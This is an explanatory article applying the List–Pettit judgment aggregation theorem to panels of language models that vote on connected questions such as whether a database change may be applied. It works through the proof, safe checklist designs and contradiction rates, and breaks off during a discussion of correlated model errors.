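# The List–Pettit judgment aggregation theorem and the design of multi-model AI systems

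## How a panel of consistent models can contradict itself

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes/no answers to connected questions into a single set of answers. Its central difficulty is that the group's answers can contradict one another even when no member's answers do. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), then proved that majority voting, like every other rule that meets a few modest-looking conditions, produces contradictory answers on some inputs. The theorem also applies when the members are AI models whose answers a program combines.

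### Three models and a database change

Suppose a software team uses three language models, A, B and C, to check each proposed database change before it goes live. The models judge whether the change was tested (P), whether it can be undone (Q) and whether it may be applied (R). Under the team's policy, R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. For one change, the models answer as follows.

| | P: tested | Q: can be undone | R: may be applied |
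|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | no |
| Model B | no | yes | no |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model follows the policy. Model A judges that the change was tested but can't be undone, so it rejects the change. Model B judges that the change can be undone but wasn't tested, so it rejects it too. Model C judges that both conditions are met and approves it. Yet two of the three models accept P, two accept Q, and two reject R. Taken together, the majority judgments in the bottom row violate the policy, because they forbid a change that was tested and can be undone.

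The contradiction arises because the majorities consist of different models. Only C belongs to the majorities for both P and Q, and C alone is outvoted on R. Any two majorities in a panel share at least one model, and a consistent model does not accept two propositions that exclude each other, so majorities of consistent models cannot accept two such propositions. But three majorities may have no model in common, and here no model accepts P, Q and the denial of R together.

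### The basic vocabulary

The *agenda* is the set of propositions to judge and their negations, here P, not-P, Q, not-Q, R and not-R. A *judgment set* contains the propositions on the agenda that one judge accepts, such as {P, not-Q, not-R} for model A. Answering "no" on Q counts as accepting not-Q, but merely declining to say "yes" counts as making no judgment on Q. A *profile* lists one judgment set for each judge. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each profile into one collective judgment set. Two examples are majority voting on each proposition and always copying model A.

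Three standards apply to judgment sets, whether a model holds them or the panel does.

- A set is *complete* if it contains one member of every pair on the agenda, so that no question stays open.
- It is *consistent* if all its members can be true together, given the policy.
- It is *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from its members.

The majority's set, {P, Q, not-R}, is complete. It is not consistent, and it is not deductively closed either, since P and Q together entail R and R is missing. (List and Pettit's own definition of consistency is thinner: a set fails it only by containing some proposition along with that proposition's negation. The majority's set passes that test, and it is closure that exposes the fault. For sets that are complete, the two ways of drawing up the standards come to the same thing.)

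Three yes/no questions allow eight combinations of answers, of which the policy permits four: yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-no. A panel of three consistent models can therefore produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles, and a satisfactory rule has to give each of them one of the four permitted results. Majority voting gives a forbidden result for six of them, which are the six ways to distribute the three sets of answers in the example above among the models. That count does not indicate how often real models would produce these profiles.

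### From a contract case to a general dilemma

The problem entered the modern literature through American law, where the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986. In their best-known illustration, from *The One and the Many* (1993), three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge finds both. Another finds a valid contract but no breach. The third finds that there was no valid contract, but that the conduct would have breached one.

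The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each issue and then apply legal doctrine to the results. Kornhauser and Sager called this the *doctrinal paradox*, and wrote in a later article, *The Many as One* (2004), that the court's choice of voting procedure determines who wins in such cases. In 1993 they had proposed a "metavote", in which the judges discuss and then vote on which procedure to use for the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the structure of the paradox to Poisson in 1837 and to the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.

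*Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) moves the problem from the courtroom to a company owned by its employees. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution, and they agree to do so only if the danger is serious and the measure would work. Three employees vote as models A, B and C do. The example involves no legal doctrine, only a group that wants reasons for what it decides, so Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. "Dilemma" replaced "paradox" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a strict paradox. It can adopt the majority view on every question and risk an irrational set of views, or it can keep its views rational and overrule a majority on at least one question.

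The same contradiction can arise when "or" joins the grounds for a decision. In another of Pettit's cases, the employees will introduce a clocking-in system if it would raise productivity *or* reassure everyone that colleagues are pulling their weight. One employee accepts only the productivity ground, one accepts only the reassurance ground and the last accepts neither. A majority therefore rejects each ground, yet a majority favours the system. A panel of models could split the same way over a policy that blocks any database change that corrupts or leaks records.

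The contradiction also doesn't depend on an agreed policy or on sorting the questions into premises and conclusions. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts judge whether greenhouse gas concentrations will pass a certain level by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free *if* they do, and whether it will be ice-free. Here the experts vote on the link between the questions too. Majorities accept the claim about concentrations and the conditional, but a majority denies that the ocean will be ice-free.

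Combined numerical estimates can also be inconsistent. In Dietrich and List's economic example, three forecasters estimate output per worker, the number of workers and GDP, and each forecaster's GDP estimate equals the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106 thousand, 26 million workers and €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. Averages are inconsistent too, since average output per worker times the average number of workers is €3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion.

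### Judgments, preferences and degrees of belief

A model may be 70 per cent confident that the change was tested, but in this theory it must accept either P or not-P. Converting confidence into judgments this way can make even a single model contradict itself. Suppose a model gives P and Q each a probability of 0.7 and treats them as independent. It must then give R a probability of 0.49. If it accepts whatever it thinks more likely than not, it accepts P and Q but rejects R. This is the same contradiction the panel produced, although the model's probabilities are coherent. The theory assumes that the answers each judge submits are consistent, and a designer who derives those answers from confidence scores cannot take that for granted.

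Preferences also differ from judgments in that, on Kornhauser and Sager's account, people have the final say over what they prefer, whereas a judgment can be wrong by a standard outside the person who makes it. In their example, three friends are choosing a restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro for its food and Lisa wants the rib place for its food. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. The bistro wins by two to one, and it would be odd to reopen the matter because the friends' reasons, if polled one by one, point to ribs. The reasons do matter for the database change, because the policy forbids the change if nobody can undo it, however many models vote for it.

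The two subjects are still closely related. In the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, three voters with consistent rankings produce majorities for x over y, for y over z and for z over x. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2011) shows that one can rewrite each ranking as judgments on propositions such as "x is preferable to y", which makes Condorcet's cycle a special case of inconsistent majority judgments. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 generalised the cycle to a wide class of rules for combining rankings.

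The difficulty here comes from the connections between questions, which the theory of judgment aggregation deals with directly. Writers on AI have tended to use Arrow's theorem instead. In *multi-agent debate*, several language models discuss a question before they settle on an answer. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) treats each model's solution as its preference, then infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal way of deciding exists. That inference seems too quick. Whether someone tested the change is a matter of fact, so some procedures will get it right more often than others, and majority voting never contradicts itself on a single yes/no question.

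### Panels and orchestrators

A *panel* here is a group of AI models, or several runs of one model, that answer the same set of questions and whose answers a program then combines. An *orchestrator* is the model or program that assigns work to other models and produces the system's output. It may poll a panel and count the votes, or it may read the panel's answers and reach its own.

Some panels grade other models' work. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small language models as judges. Three judges each give a verdict on an answer, and the majority label becomes the panel's verdict. If no label gets two votes, the result is "undefined".

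In some panels, the models discuss a problem before deciding. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, gave three copies of one Llama 3 model different expert roles, let them discuss a problem and compared seven ways of reaching a decision, from a simple vote to unanimous consent. Voting did 13.2% better than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. Llama 3 is weak by present standards, and the size of these gaps may not hold for newer models, but the experiment varied only the decision procedure, so it is fair evidence that the procedure matters.

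In a third design, an orchestrator merges the models' answers. *ORCH* (2026) describes a system that sends a question to models from three providers in parallel and passes their analyses to a merger, which issues the final decision. Perplexity's Model Council, a commercial product from early 2026, is similar. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council Aims to Fix the Model Choice Problem*, a synthesiser model combines three models' responses and marks where they diverge. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* is probably the closest to the database example. It has models from several providers review the same code and combines their feedback by consensus.

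The usual argument for taking a majority vote among models is Condorcet's jury theorem. If three models each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and adding more such models would improve this further. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) discusses the theorem for people who consult several AI systems. Independence is a strong assumption because judges often rely on similar information, as List says of groups generally in LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026). Even when errors are independent, the theorem covers only one question at a time. The tests that Kaesberg and colleagues ran have the same limit, and a benchmark that scores each question separately cannot detect when a panel gives answers that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

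### What a contradictory record does to later steps

Contradiction causes problems when other parts of a system act on the panel's verdicts. Suppose the orchestrator writes the three majority verdicts on the database change to a shared log. A deployment agent looks up R, finds "may not be applied" and holds the change back. A planning agent looks up P and Q, applies the policy, concludes that the change may go ahead and schedules work that depends on it. Both agents have followed the log correctly. An engineer investigating why the change is stuck will find no failed condition to fix. The problem is worse for a program that reasons by classical logic, because any statement follows from a contradiction, including that every change may be applied.

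List objects that inconsistent judgments give no guidance for action. Pettit adds that nobody can hold such a group to its word, since the reasons it has endorsed need not support what it goes on to do. Kornhauser and Sager reply that Pettit asks for something groups cannot fully have. In a paradoxical case, they argue, a group cannot consistently follow both its votes on the reasons and its vote on the outcome, and anyone who favours one over the other must justify that choice. This is a serious objection to the view that the votes on reasons should always win, but it does not make the contradictory log usable.

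The questions can arise at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to vote on whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier decisions bear on the answer. AI systems that store verdicts and reuse them later are in the same position. A panel could record on Monday that a change was tested, on Tuesday that it can be undone and on Wednesday that it may not be applied. An engineer who checked only Wednesday's vote would find nothing wrong.

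## The theorem and its proof

List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity, systematicity and collective rationality once the agenda contains two logically unconnected propositions and their conjunction. The theorem therefore rules out a whole family of alternatives that a designer might try after majority voting produces a contradictory record, such as voting with a higher threshold. The proof takes about two pages and uses little more than counting.

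### The four conditions

Let the panel have *n* ≥ 2 models. Model *i* submits a judgment set Jᵢ, and the aggregation rule F turns the profile (J₁, …, Jₙ) into a collective judgment set F(J₁, …, Jₙ).

*Universal domain* requires F to give an output for every profile in which each Jᵢ is complete, consistent and deductively closed. For three models judging the database change, that means all 64 profiles. The program can't refuse a profile, send the models back for more discussion or pass the case to an engineer. The condition doesn't cover models that contradict themselves, and List and Pettit concede that real judges will often fall short of this standard. This limit makes the theorem stronger, because a rule that also had to handle badly behaved inputs would still have to handle the well-behaved ones, and those are enough to produce the impossibility.

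*Anonymity* requires that F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(J′₁, …, J′ₙ) whenever the second profile is a reordering of the first. If models A and C swap their answers, the result stays the same. This is an obvious requirement when the panel is several runs of one model. It is more restrictive when the models come from different providers, because the program cannot give extra weight to the model with the best record on database questions.

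*Systematicity* needs one more piece of notation. For any proposition φ on the agenda, let δᵢ(φ) be 1 if model *i* accepts φ and 0 if it doesn't. Systematicity requires a single function *f*, from strings of *n* zeros and ones to {0, 1}, such that for every profile and every φ:

φ is in F(J₁, …, Jₙ) if and only if *f*(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1.

Systematicity restricts how the program fills in the bottom row of a table of votes. The program must compute each cell only from the column above it, and it must use the same formula in every column. List calls the first restriction *independence* and the second *neutrality*. Neutrality also covers negations, so any pattern of votes that is enough to accept R must be enough to accept not-R. A policy of blocking the change unless all three models approve it therefore violates systematicity, because R needs three votes while not-R needs only one.

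*Collective rationality* requires the panel's answers, F(J₁, …, Jₙ), to be complete, consistent and deductively closed, as each model's own answers must be. With an odd number of models, majority voting meets the first three conditions but fails this one.

The proof needs only P, Q, P∧Q ("P and Q") and not-(P∧Q). The agenda also contains not-P and not-Q, which the proof doesn't use. In the database example, the policy makes R equivalent to P∧Q, so R can replace P∧Q below. *Judgment aggregation* (List 2012) restates the theorem for agendas that contain "P or Q" or "if P then Q" instead of P∧Q.

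### Reducing every rule to a count

The proof starts by supposing that some rule F does meet all four conditions, and then derives a contradiction.

By systematicity, the verdict on a proposition is a function *f* of the string of votes on it. With three models, *f*(1, 1, 0) is the verdict on any proposition that the first two models accept and the third doesn't. If the second and third models swap their judgment sets, the string becomes (1, 0, 1). By anonymity the result can't change, so *f*(1, 0, 1) = *f*(1, 1, 0). The same argument works for any other swap, because universal domain allows all the profiles it needs. So the verdict on a proposition depends only on how many models accept it.

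A list of winning numbers therefore describes F completely. For three models, majority voting has the winning numbers 2 and 3, and a unanimity rule has only 3. A rule that accepts whatever at least one model accepts has 1, 2 and 3. A perverse minority rule, which accepts whatever fewer than half the models accept, has 0 and 1. Each of the four possible counts, 0 to 3, either wins or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates for F.

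### One profile defeats all sixteen

For three judges, the profile that List and Pettit construct is the database example. The table below adds a column for not-R.

| | P | Q | R | not-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | no | yes |
| Model B | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Number of supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

P, Q and not-R have two supporters each, so F must accept all three or none of them.

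Suppose two supporters are enough. Then F accepts P, Q and not-R. Since P and Q together entail R, deductive closure requires F to accept R as well. Now F accepts both R and not-R, which violates consistency.

Suppose instead that two supporters are not enough. Then F accepts none of P, Q and not-R. By completeness F must accept either R or not-R, so it accepts R. But R entails P, so deductive closure requires F to accept P, which is a contradiction.

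Under each of the sixteen rules, two supporters are either enough or not enough, so all sixteen fail on this profile, though not all in the same way.

| Rule | Winning numbers | What it accepts here | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2, 3 | P, Q, not-R | It forbids a change that meets both requirements |
| Unanimity | 3 | nothing | It leaves every question open |
| Any one supporter | 1, 2, 3 | all three propositions and their negations | It contradicts itself on every question |
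| Minority | 0, 1 | not-P, not-Q, R | It permits a change that meets neither requirement |

The table already covers supermajority rules. With three models, a threshold of "at least two thirds" is the same as majority voting, and "more than two thirds" is the same as unanimity. Raising the threshold above two thirds therefore removes the contradiction in this example, but it also leaves no verdict on anything.

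The proof extends to larger odd panels by adding models two at a time, one that accepts P, Q and R and one that rejects all three. The first adds one supporter each for P and Q, and the second adds one for not-R, so the three propositions still have equal support. In a panel of *n* models, each has (*n* + 1)/2 supporters, such as three of five or 51 of 101, and the argument runs as before. Adding models therefore never makes a rule of this kind safe on every profile, although it may change how often the bad profiles occur.

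### Even panels

When the number of models is even, a tie is enough to produce a contradiction. In a panel of two, models A and C, one accepts R and the other accepts not-R. Each proposition has one supporter, so F must accept both, which violates consistency, or neither, which violates completeness. For a panel of four, take A, B, C and a second model that answers as C does, so that R and not-R have two supporters each. For larger even panels, adding the same pairs as before keeps R and not-R tied.

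The rule also fails when the number of judges is odd, even though complete and consistent judges can't tie in that case. List and Pettit use this case to answer an objection they anticipate, that the theorem is only about ties, as this half of the proof can suggest.

A tie-breaking convention doesn't guarantee consistent answers from panels with an even number of models. Suppose four models vote and ties go to "no". This rule violates systematicity, since R and not-R can get two votes each and be treated differently, so the theorem no longer applies to it. But the rule can still produce a contradiction. In the panel of four just described, three models accept P, three accept Q and R is tied, so the panel again accepts P and Q but rejects R. If ties go to "yes" instead, the same contradiction arises when two models answer as A does and two answer as B does. P and Q both tie and are accepted,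 while R gets no votes and is rejected.

### Is systematicity too much to ask?

In a 2004 follow-up paper, List and Pettit looked for what drives the result, drawing on Donald Saari's observation about voting over preferences. If two models in the database example instead answered yes, yes, no and the third answered no, no, yes, every model would violate the policy, but the totals would still be two supporters for P, two for Q and one for R. A rule that uses only totals must treat the two panels alike, so it can't make use of the fact that the models in the original panel were consistent.

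They offer two interpretations. One is that the conditions are reasonable, and that the lost information explains why a paradox arises. The other is that the conditions were a bad idea, because nobody should expect a rule that ignores whether its inputs are consistent to produce consistent outputs. They don't choose between the two. The second seems more useful for a designer, since the program that combines the models' answers has each model's full set in memory and doesn't have to discard everything except the column totals.

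In their 2002 paper, List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable" and anonymity "compelling", but they introduce systematicity as somewhat more controversial and concede in a note that it is a demanding condition. The obvious objection is to independence, which forbids the program to look at the models' answers on P and Q when it settles R, even though those answers bear directly on R. In the same note, List and Pettit suggest relaxing neutrality instead, so that a rule need only give equal treatment to propositions of the same logical form. They leave the question of whether the impossibility would survive that change to future research.

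For the database checklist, relaxing neutrality is enough. Consider a veto rule, which accepts each of P, Q and R only if every model accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. Every question gets an answer. If P and Q both pass, every model accepts both and therefore accepts R, so R passes too. If R passes, every model accepts R and therefore P and Q, so those pass as well. The result always fits the policy, and the rule meets universal domain, anonymity, independence and collective rationality, giving up only the equal treatment of "yes" and "no".

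In the example, the change is now recorded as untested, irreversible and not to be applied, although two of the three models judged that it was tested and two judged that it can be undone. This method may be tolerable for a safety check where a false "yes" does far more harm than a false "no", but it is a poor way to find out the facts about the change.

The veto also fails on a slightly richer checklist. Suppose we add a fourth question, S, whether the change needs a full backup first, and the policy requires a backup exactly when the change was tested but can't be undone. Two models answer as C does and one as A does. All three accept P, so P passes. One model rejects Q, so the veto records not-Q. The policy now requires a backup, but only one model accepts S, so the veto records not-S. List reports a general result that on agendas as tightly connected as this one, a rule that satisfies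 universal domain, independence and collective rationality, and that respects unanimous judgments, can only copy one fixed model. Dropping neutrality alone therefore works for only some checklists, and most of the alternatives give up independence, the other part of systematicity.

### Which checklists are at risk

Only some sets of connected questions are dangerous. The test for this uses *minimal inconsistent sets*, which are sets of propositions that can't all be true, though the members of any smaller subset can. For example, {P, not-P} is a minimal inconsistent set with two members. The database example has one with three, {P, Q, not-R}, because any two of its members can be true together but all three can't.

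Majority voting on an agenda gives a consistent result for every profile exactly when no minimal inconsistent subset of the agenda has three or more members. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved this in 2007, and *Advanced Judgement Aggregation* (Endriss 2012) gives a short version of the proof.

Suppose first that every minimal inconsistent set has at most two members. If majorities accepted an inconsistent set, it would contain two propositions that exclude each other. Any two majorities share a model, so at least one model would have to accept both propositions, which no consistent model does.

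Now suppose a minimal inconsistent set has three or more members. Pick any three, and let each of three models reject a different one and accept everything else in the set. Each model is consistent, because removing any member from the set makes it consistent. But each of the three chosen propositions still gets two votes out of three, and any others get all three, so majorities accept the whole inconsistent set. The database example is built this way, with A rejecting Q, B rejecting P and C rejecting not-R.

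Here is a checklist that passes the test.

1. The change passed its tests on a copy of the database.
2. It passed on the copy and on the staging server.
3. It passed on the copy, on the staging server and in a live trial.

The questions are connected, since a "yes" to any of them commits a model to "yes" on the earlier ones. But a set of answers is inconsistent only if it affirms a later item and denies an earlier one, so any inconsistency can be traced to just two propositions. Each model's answers amount to a judgment of how far the change got, and the majority answers match those of the middle model when the models are ordered by that judgment. The majority answers are therefore consistent whenever each model's answers are.

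The original checklist (tested, can be undone, may be applied) fails the test because of {P, Q, not-R}. A designer can make it safe by removing a question, but it matters which one. The course slides *Judgment Aggregation June Project* give an agenda with only P and P∧Q, plus their negations, as an example that is connected and still safe for majority voting. For the database change, this means asking whether it was tested and whether it may be applied, but not whether it can be undone. In the standing example, the panel then answers "tested" and "may not be applied". Those answers are consistent, but they hide the disagreement without resolving it. Together with the policy, they imply that the change can't be undone, which two of the three models would deny if asked.

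Removing R leaves two unconnected questions, and Endriss (2016) points out in *Judgment Aggregation* that majority voting never produces an inconsistency on such an agenda. The system still needs a verdict on R, so the program has to compute it from the other two answers.

Checking a long checklist by machine can be hard. The *June Project* slides give the problem's complexity as Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete, but this describes the worst case as agendas grow. Ten yes/no questions allow only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of yes, no and blank, and a program can check them all quickly.

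The test is exact for majority voting. For the wider family of rules in the theorem, List describes an exception for agendas whose propositions are connected only by "not" and "if and only if". Suppose three models judge P, Q and E, where E holds exactly when P and Q have the same answer. Majority voting can fail here because {P, Q, not-E} is a minimal inconsistent set with three members. A rule that accepts a proposition when an odd number of the models accept it does not fail. Each consistent model says "yes" to either one or all three of the propositions, so the three models together cast an odd number of "yes" votes. Either one or all three propositions must then receive an odd number of votes and be accepted. Both outcomes are consistent, and the rule meets all four conditions.

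Nobody would want to use this rule, because it accepts P with one vote but rejects P with two. Adding a *monotonicity* condition excludes such rules, since it requires that extra support for an accepted proposition never leads to its rejection. With this condition, the impossibility covers every agenda that has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions.

### When the answers are numbers

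Many panels produce estimates instead of verdicts. Dietrich and List extended the impossibility result to such panels in 2026. The table gives the full estimates of the three forecasters in their GDP example.

| | Output per worker (€ thousand) | Workers (million) | GDP (€ billion) | Product of the first two (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Forecaster 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
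| Forecaster 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 | 3,090 |

The median fails for much the same reason as the majority did. Forecaster 3 gives the median for output per worker and for the number of workers, but forecaster 1 gives the median for GDP, so the three medians don't all come from the same person. The average fails because an average of products equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated across forecasters, and here those who expect fewer workers expect more output from each. This negative covariance accounts for the whole gap of about €74 billion.

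The agenda test carries over too. An output of €106 thousand per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion can't all be right, though any two of them can be right together. Dietrich and List call a problem *non-simple* if it has a minimal clash of this kind among three or more variables. They prove in Theorem 1 that no aggregation rule for a non-simple problem has all of the following properties.

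- *Universality*: the rule handles every profile of consistent estimates.
- *Collective rationality*: its output is consistent.
- *Anonymity*: it ignores who submitted which estimates.
- *Pairwise neutrality*: when the panel splits into two camps and one camp's estimates prevail, the same camp would still prevail if the two camps exchanged estimates.
- *Issuewise independence*: the collective value of a variable depends only on the individual estimates of that variable.
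- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if a judge switches to the collective set of estimates, the collective set stays as it was.

This list keeps the 2002 theorem's independence condition but no longer requires the same formula for every question. It adds pairwise neutrality and reinforcement monotonicity, which rule out the two exceptions above. Yes/no questions are a special case of the new theorem. The veto rule violates pairwise neutrality because a camp that says "no" to everything beats a camp that says "yes" to everything, whichever models are in each camp. The odd-number rule violates reinforcement monotonicity because a proposition that wins with one supporter can lose when it gains a second.

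The median has every property except collective rationality. Averaging also lacks reinforcement monotonicity. If two judges estimate 10 and two estimate 20, the average is 15, but if one of the judges who estimated 10 then switches to 15, the average rises to 16.25. Other rules do guarantee consistent output. One adopts the complete set of estimates that the most judges submitted, and another picks the consistent set closest to all the submissions, but both give up issuewise independence.

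The theorem doesn't require the judges to agree on how the variables are connected. Dietrich and List show that the connection can become a variable too, with one value for "GDP is the product" and another for, say, "GDP is the sum". Each judge then has to be consistent with the connection it has chosen. A panel of models estimating a project's cost could disagree in this way about which items the total includes. Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one use of their framework, and List made the same point to LMU.

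They regard the first four properties as hard to drop and the last two as more open to dispute. For example, they ask why the collective GDP figure should ignore what the panel thinks about productivity and employment. They still keep independence, mainly because without it a judge can sometimes change the result on one question by misreporting its view on another.

### Choosing which condition to drop

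A system that handles connected questions must relax at least one of the theorem's conditions. List and Pettit classify the options by the condition each relaxes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds distance-based methods, which come from computer scientists' work on merging databases. Of the three parts of collective rationality, List and Pettit think only completeness is worth relaxing, because giving up either of the others leaves a record that can hardly guide action. A design can also relax more than one condition. For example, a system in which an orchestrator decides only when the panel's votes clash departs from both anonymity and systematicity.

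| Condition dropped | Design | How the system reaches its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | One deciding orchestrator | It adopts the judgments of one designated model |
| Systematicity | Votes on premises | The panel votes on P and Q, and the program derives R |
| Systematicity | Fixed order of decisions | The panel votes on one question at a time, and earlier answers bind later ones |
| Systematicity | Distance-based merging | The program picks the consistent set of answers closest to the models' own |
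| Universal domain | Restricted inputs | The system admits only profiles on which majorities can't clash |
| Collective rationality (completeness) | Weaker outputs | The panel leaves some questions open or reports probabilities |

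## How often the contradiction arises with language models

The theorem shows that a panel can contradict itself, but not how often it will. If all 64 profiles of three models were equally likely, the six with an inconsistent majority would come up 9.4% of the time. Real models don't answer at random, though, and the rate depends heavily on how accurate they are and whether they make the same mistakes.

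### Three models and a growing list of premises

List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, calculated how often the contradiction arises when judges form their judgments independently. With three judges, it arises only when each judge holds a different one of the three judgment sets in the database example. The sets can be assigned to the judges in six ways, so the rate is six times the product of the sets' probabilities.

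Suppose that the database change was in fact tested and can in fact be undone, and that each model judges each of these premises correctly with probability *p*, independently. A model then accepts both premises with probability *p*², only P with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and only Q with the same probability. The panel contradicts itself with probability

6 × *p*² × *p*(1 − *p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) = 6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)².

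At *p* = 0.8 the contradiction rate is 9.8%, slightly higher than for random answers. The rate peaks at 13.2% when *p* is two thirds, then falls to 3.9% at 0.9 and 0.06% at 0.99.

Contradictions are rarer when the change fails a requirement. With 80% accuracy, the rate is 2.5% if one premise is false and 0.6% if both are. So the problem mostly affects changes that should go ahead. When a contradiction arises for one of these changes, the majorities are right about both premises but wrong about the conclusion.

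The contradiction arises more often when a policy lists more premises. The table assumes that a change must meet every premise on the list and that it does meet them all. The last column gives a threshold for large panels, derived below.

| Number of premises | Three models, each 80% accurate per premise | Three models, each 90% accurate per premise | Critical accuracy for a large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
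| 2 | 9.8% | 3.9% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 32.6% | 23.3% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 30.1% | 47.3% | 0.93 |

If three models are each 90% accurate on ten requirements, their majority votes will contradict each other on almost half of the changes that meet all ten. At 80% accuracy, the contradiction rate falls slightly between five and ten requirements, because the majority more often wrongly judges a requirement unmet, which makes the record consistent but false. With ten requirements, this happens two thirds of the time.

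### Why a larger panel can make it worse

As a panel grows, the share of models that accept a proposition approaches the probability that any one model accepts it. If a model accepts each of *k* true premises with probability *p*, support for each premise approaches *p*, while support for the conclusion approaches *pᵏ* because a model accepts the conclusion only if it accepts every premise.

When all *k* premises are true and *p* is above one half but *pᵏ* is below it, majorities in a large panel accept every premise and reject the conclusion, so the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 as the panel grows. It approaches 0 if *pᵏ* is above one half. The critical accuracy is therefore the *k*-th root of 0.5. A panel of 101 models that are each 80% accurate contradicts itself only about 0.2% of the time with two true premises. With ten true premises and 90% accuracy, it does so more than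 99% of the time, because each model accepts the conclusion only 35% of the time. If any premise is false and the models are better than chance, the contradiction disappears in large panels because majorities reject both the false premise and the conclusion.

The working-paper version of List's article, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), shows that a small change in the judges' probabilities can greatly change how often a large panel contradicts itself. If each judge has a 49% chance of accepting both premises and a 20% chance of accepting each one alone, a panel of 1,501 contradicts itself 78% of the time. Raising the 49% to 51% cuts the rate to 22%. Smaller panels can also contradict themselves often. When the judges divide almost evenly among the three judgment sets in the database example, the rate is 22% for three judges and 91% for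 31.

In List's comparison, when judges are only slightly better than chance, Condorcet's cycles disappear as the group grows, but contradictions between premises and conclusion become almost certain if the premises are true. Findings that cycles are rare in large electorates therefore don't apply to a panel with a checklist.

List also notes that the calculation depends on each judge's errors on P and Q being independent. If a model is right about Q exactly when it is right about P, it accepts both or neither, and the panel's verdicts can't contradict each other. Models might come close to this if both answers depended on reading the same migration script correctly.

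### When the contradiction disappears

Dietrich and List (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion for judges who are independent, equally reliable and competent on every question. By their Theorem 4, the median rule, which is majority voting for yes/no questions, becomes more accurate on every question as the group grows, approaching 100% accuracy. Because the true answers are consistent with one another, the probability of an inconsistent result falls to zero.

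The two results agree once we apply the competence assumption to the conclusion as well. On a yes/no question, competence means being right more than half the time, whichever answer is true. A model that is 70% accurate on each of two premises accepts a true conclusion only 49% of the time, so it isn't competent on R and Theorem 4 doesn't apply. At 80% accuracy, it accepts a true conclusion 64% of the time, and the theorem does apply. The theorem applies only above the critical accuracy of 71%.

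Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 "very unrealistic". The assumption that judges are equally reliable matters least, because accuracy still approaches 100% if they are competent on average. A more serious problem is that judges often share evidence, which can mislead them all. Theorem 5 therefore treats such common causes as part of the situation and assumes only that judges *tend* to be competent, meaning that an accuracy of, say, 60% is at least as likely as one of 40%. Accuracy still rises with group size but levels off below 100% unless the judges are competent in every situation.

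Theorem 5 covers accuracy on each question and doesn't guarantee consistency between questions. If half of all database changes are easy, with models 95% accurate on each premise, and half are hard, with models 65% accurate, average accuracy is 80%. Among changes that meet both requirements, a panel of three contradicts itself about 7% of the time, compared with 9.8% for models that are 80% accurate on every change. A very large panel contradicts itself on nearly all the hard ones, because each model accepts the true conclusion only 42% of the time. That amounts to about half of these changes, whereas a very large panel with uniform 80% accuracy would contradict itself on almost none. Both cases get the same score on a benchmark that reports only average accuracy.

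### Errors that models share

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a result about a continuous version of this problem. Each model's answer depends on a hidden score that combines a random factor shared by all the models with noise specific to that model. For each value of the shared factor, the proportion of models that err approaches a fixed limit as the panel grows, and the majority is wrong whenever that limit exceeds one half.

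If models are 80% accurate and their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the formula implies that even an infinitely large panel is wrong on about 12% of questions. If the same factor also governs both premises of a database change, the panel contradicts itself on about 14% of the changes that meet both requirements. These are the changes for which the common factor leaves each model between 50% and 71% accurate on each premise.

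Several recent studies have measured how far real models share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences from each of three datasets. In the main one, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which Kohli converts into an effective number of independent votes:

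9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

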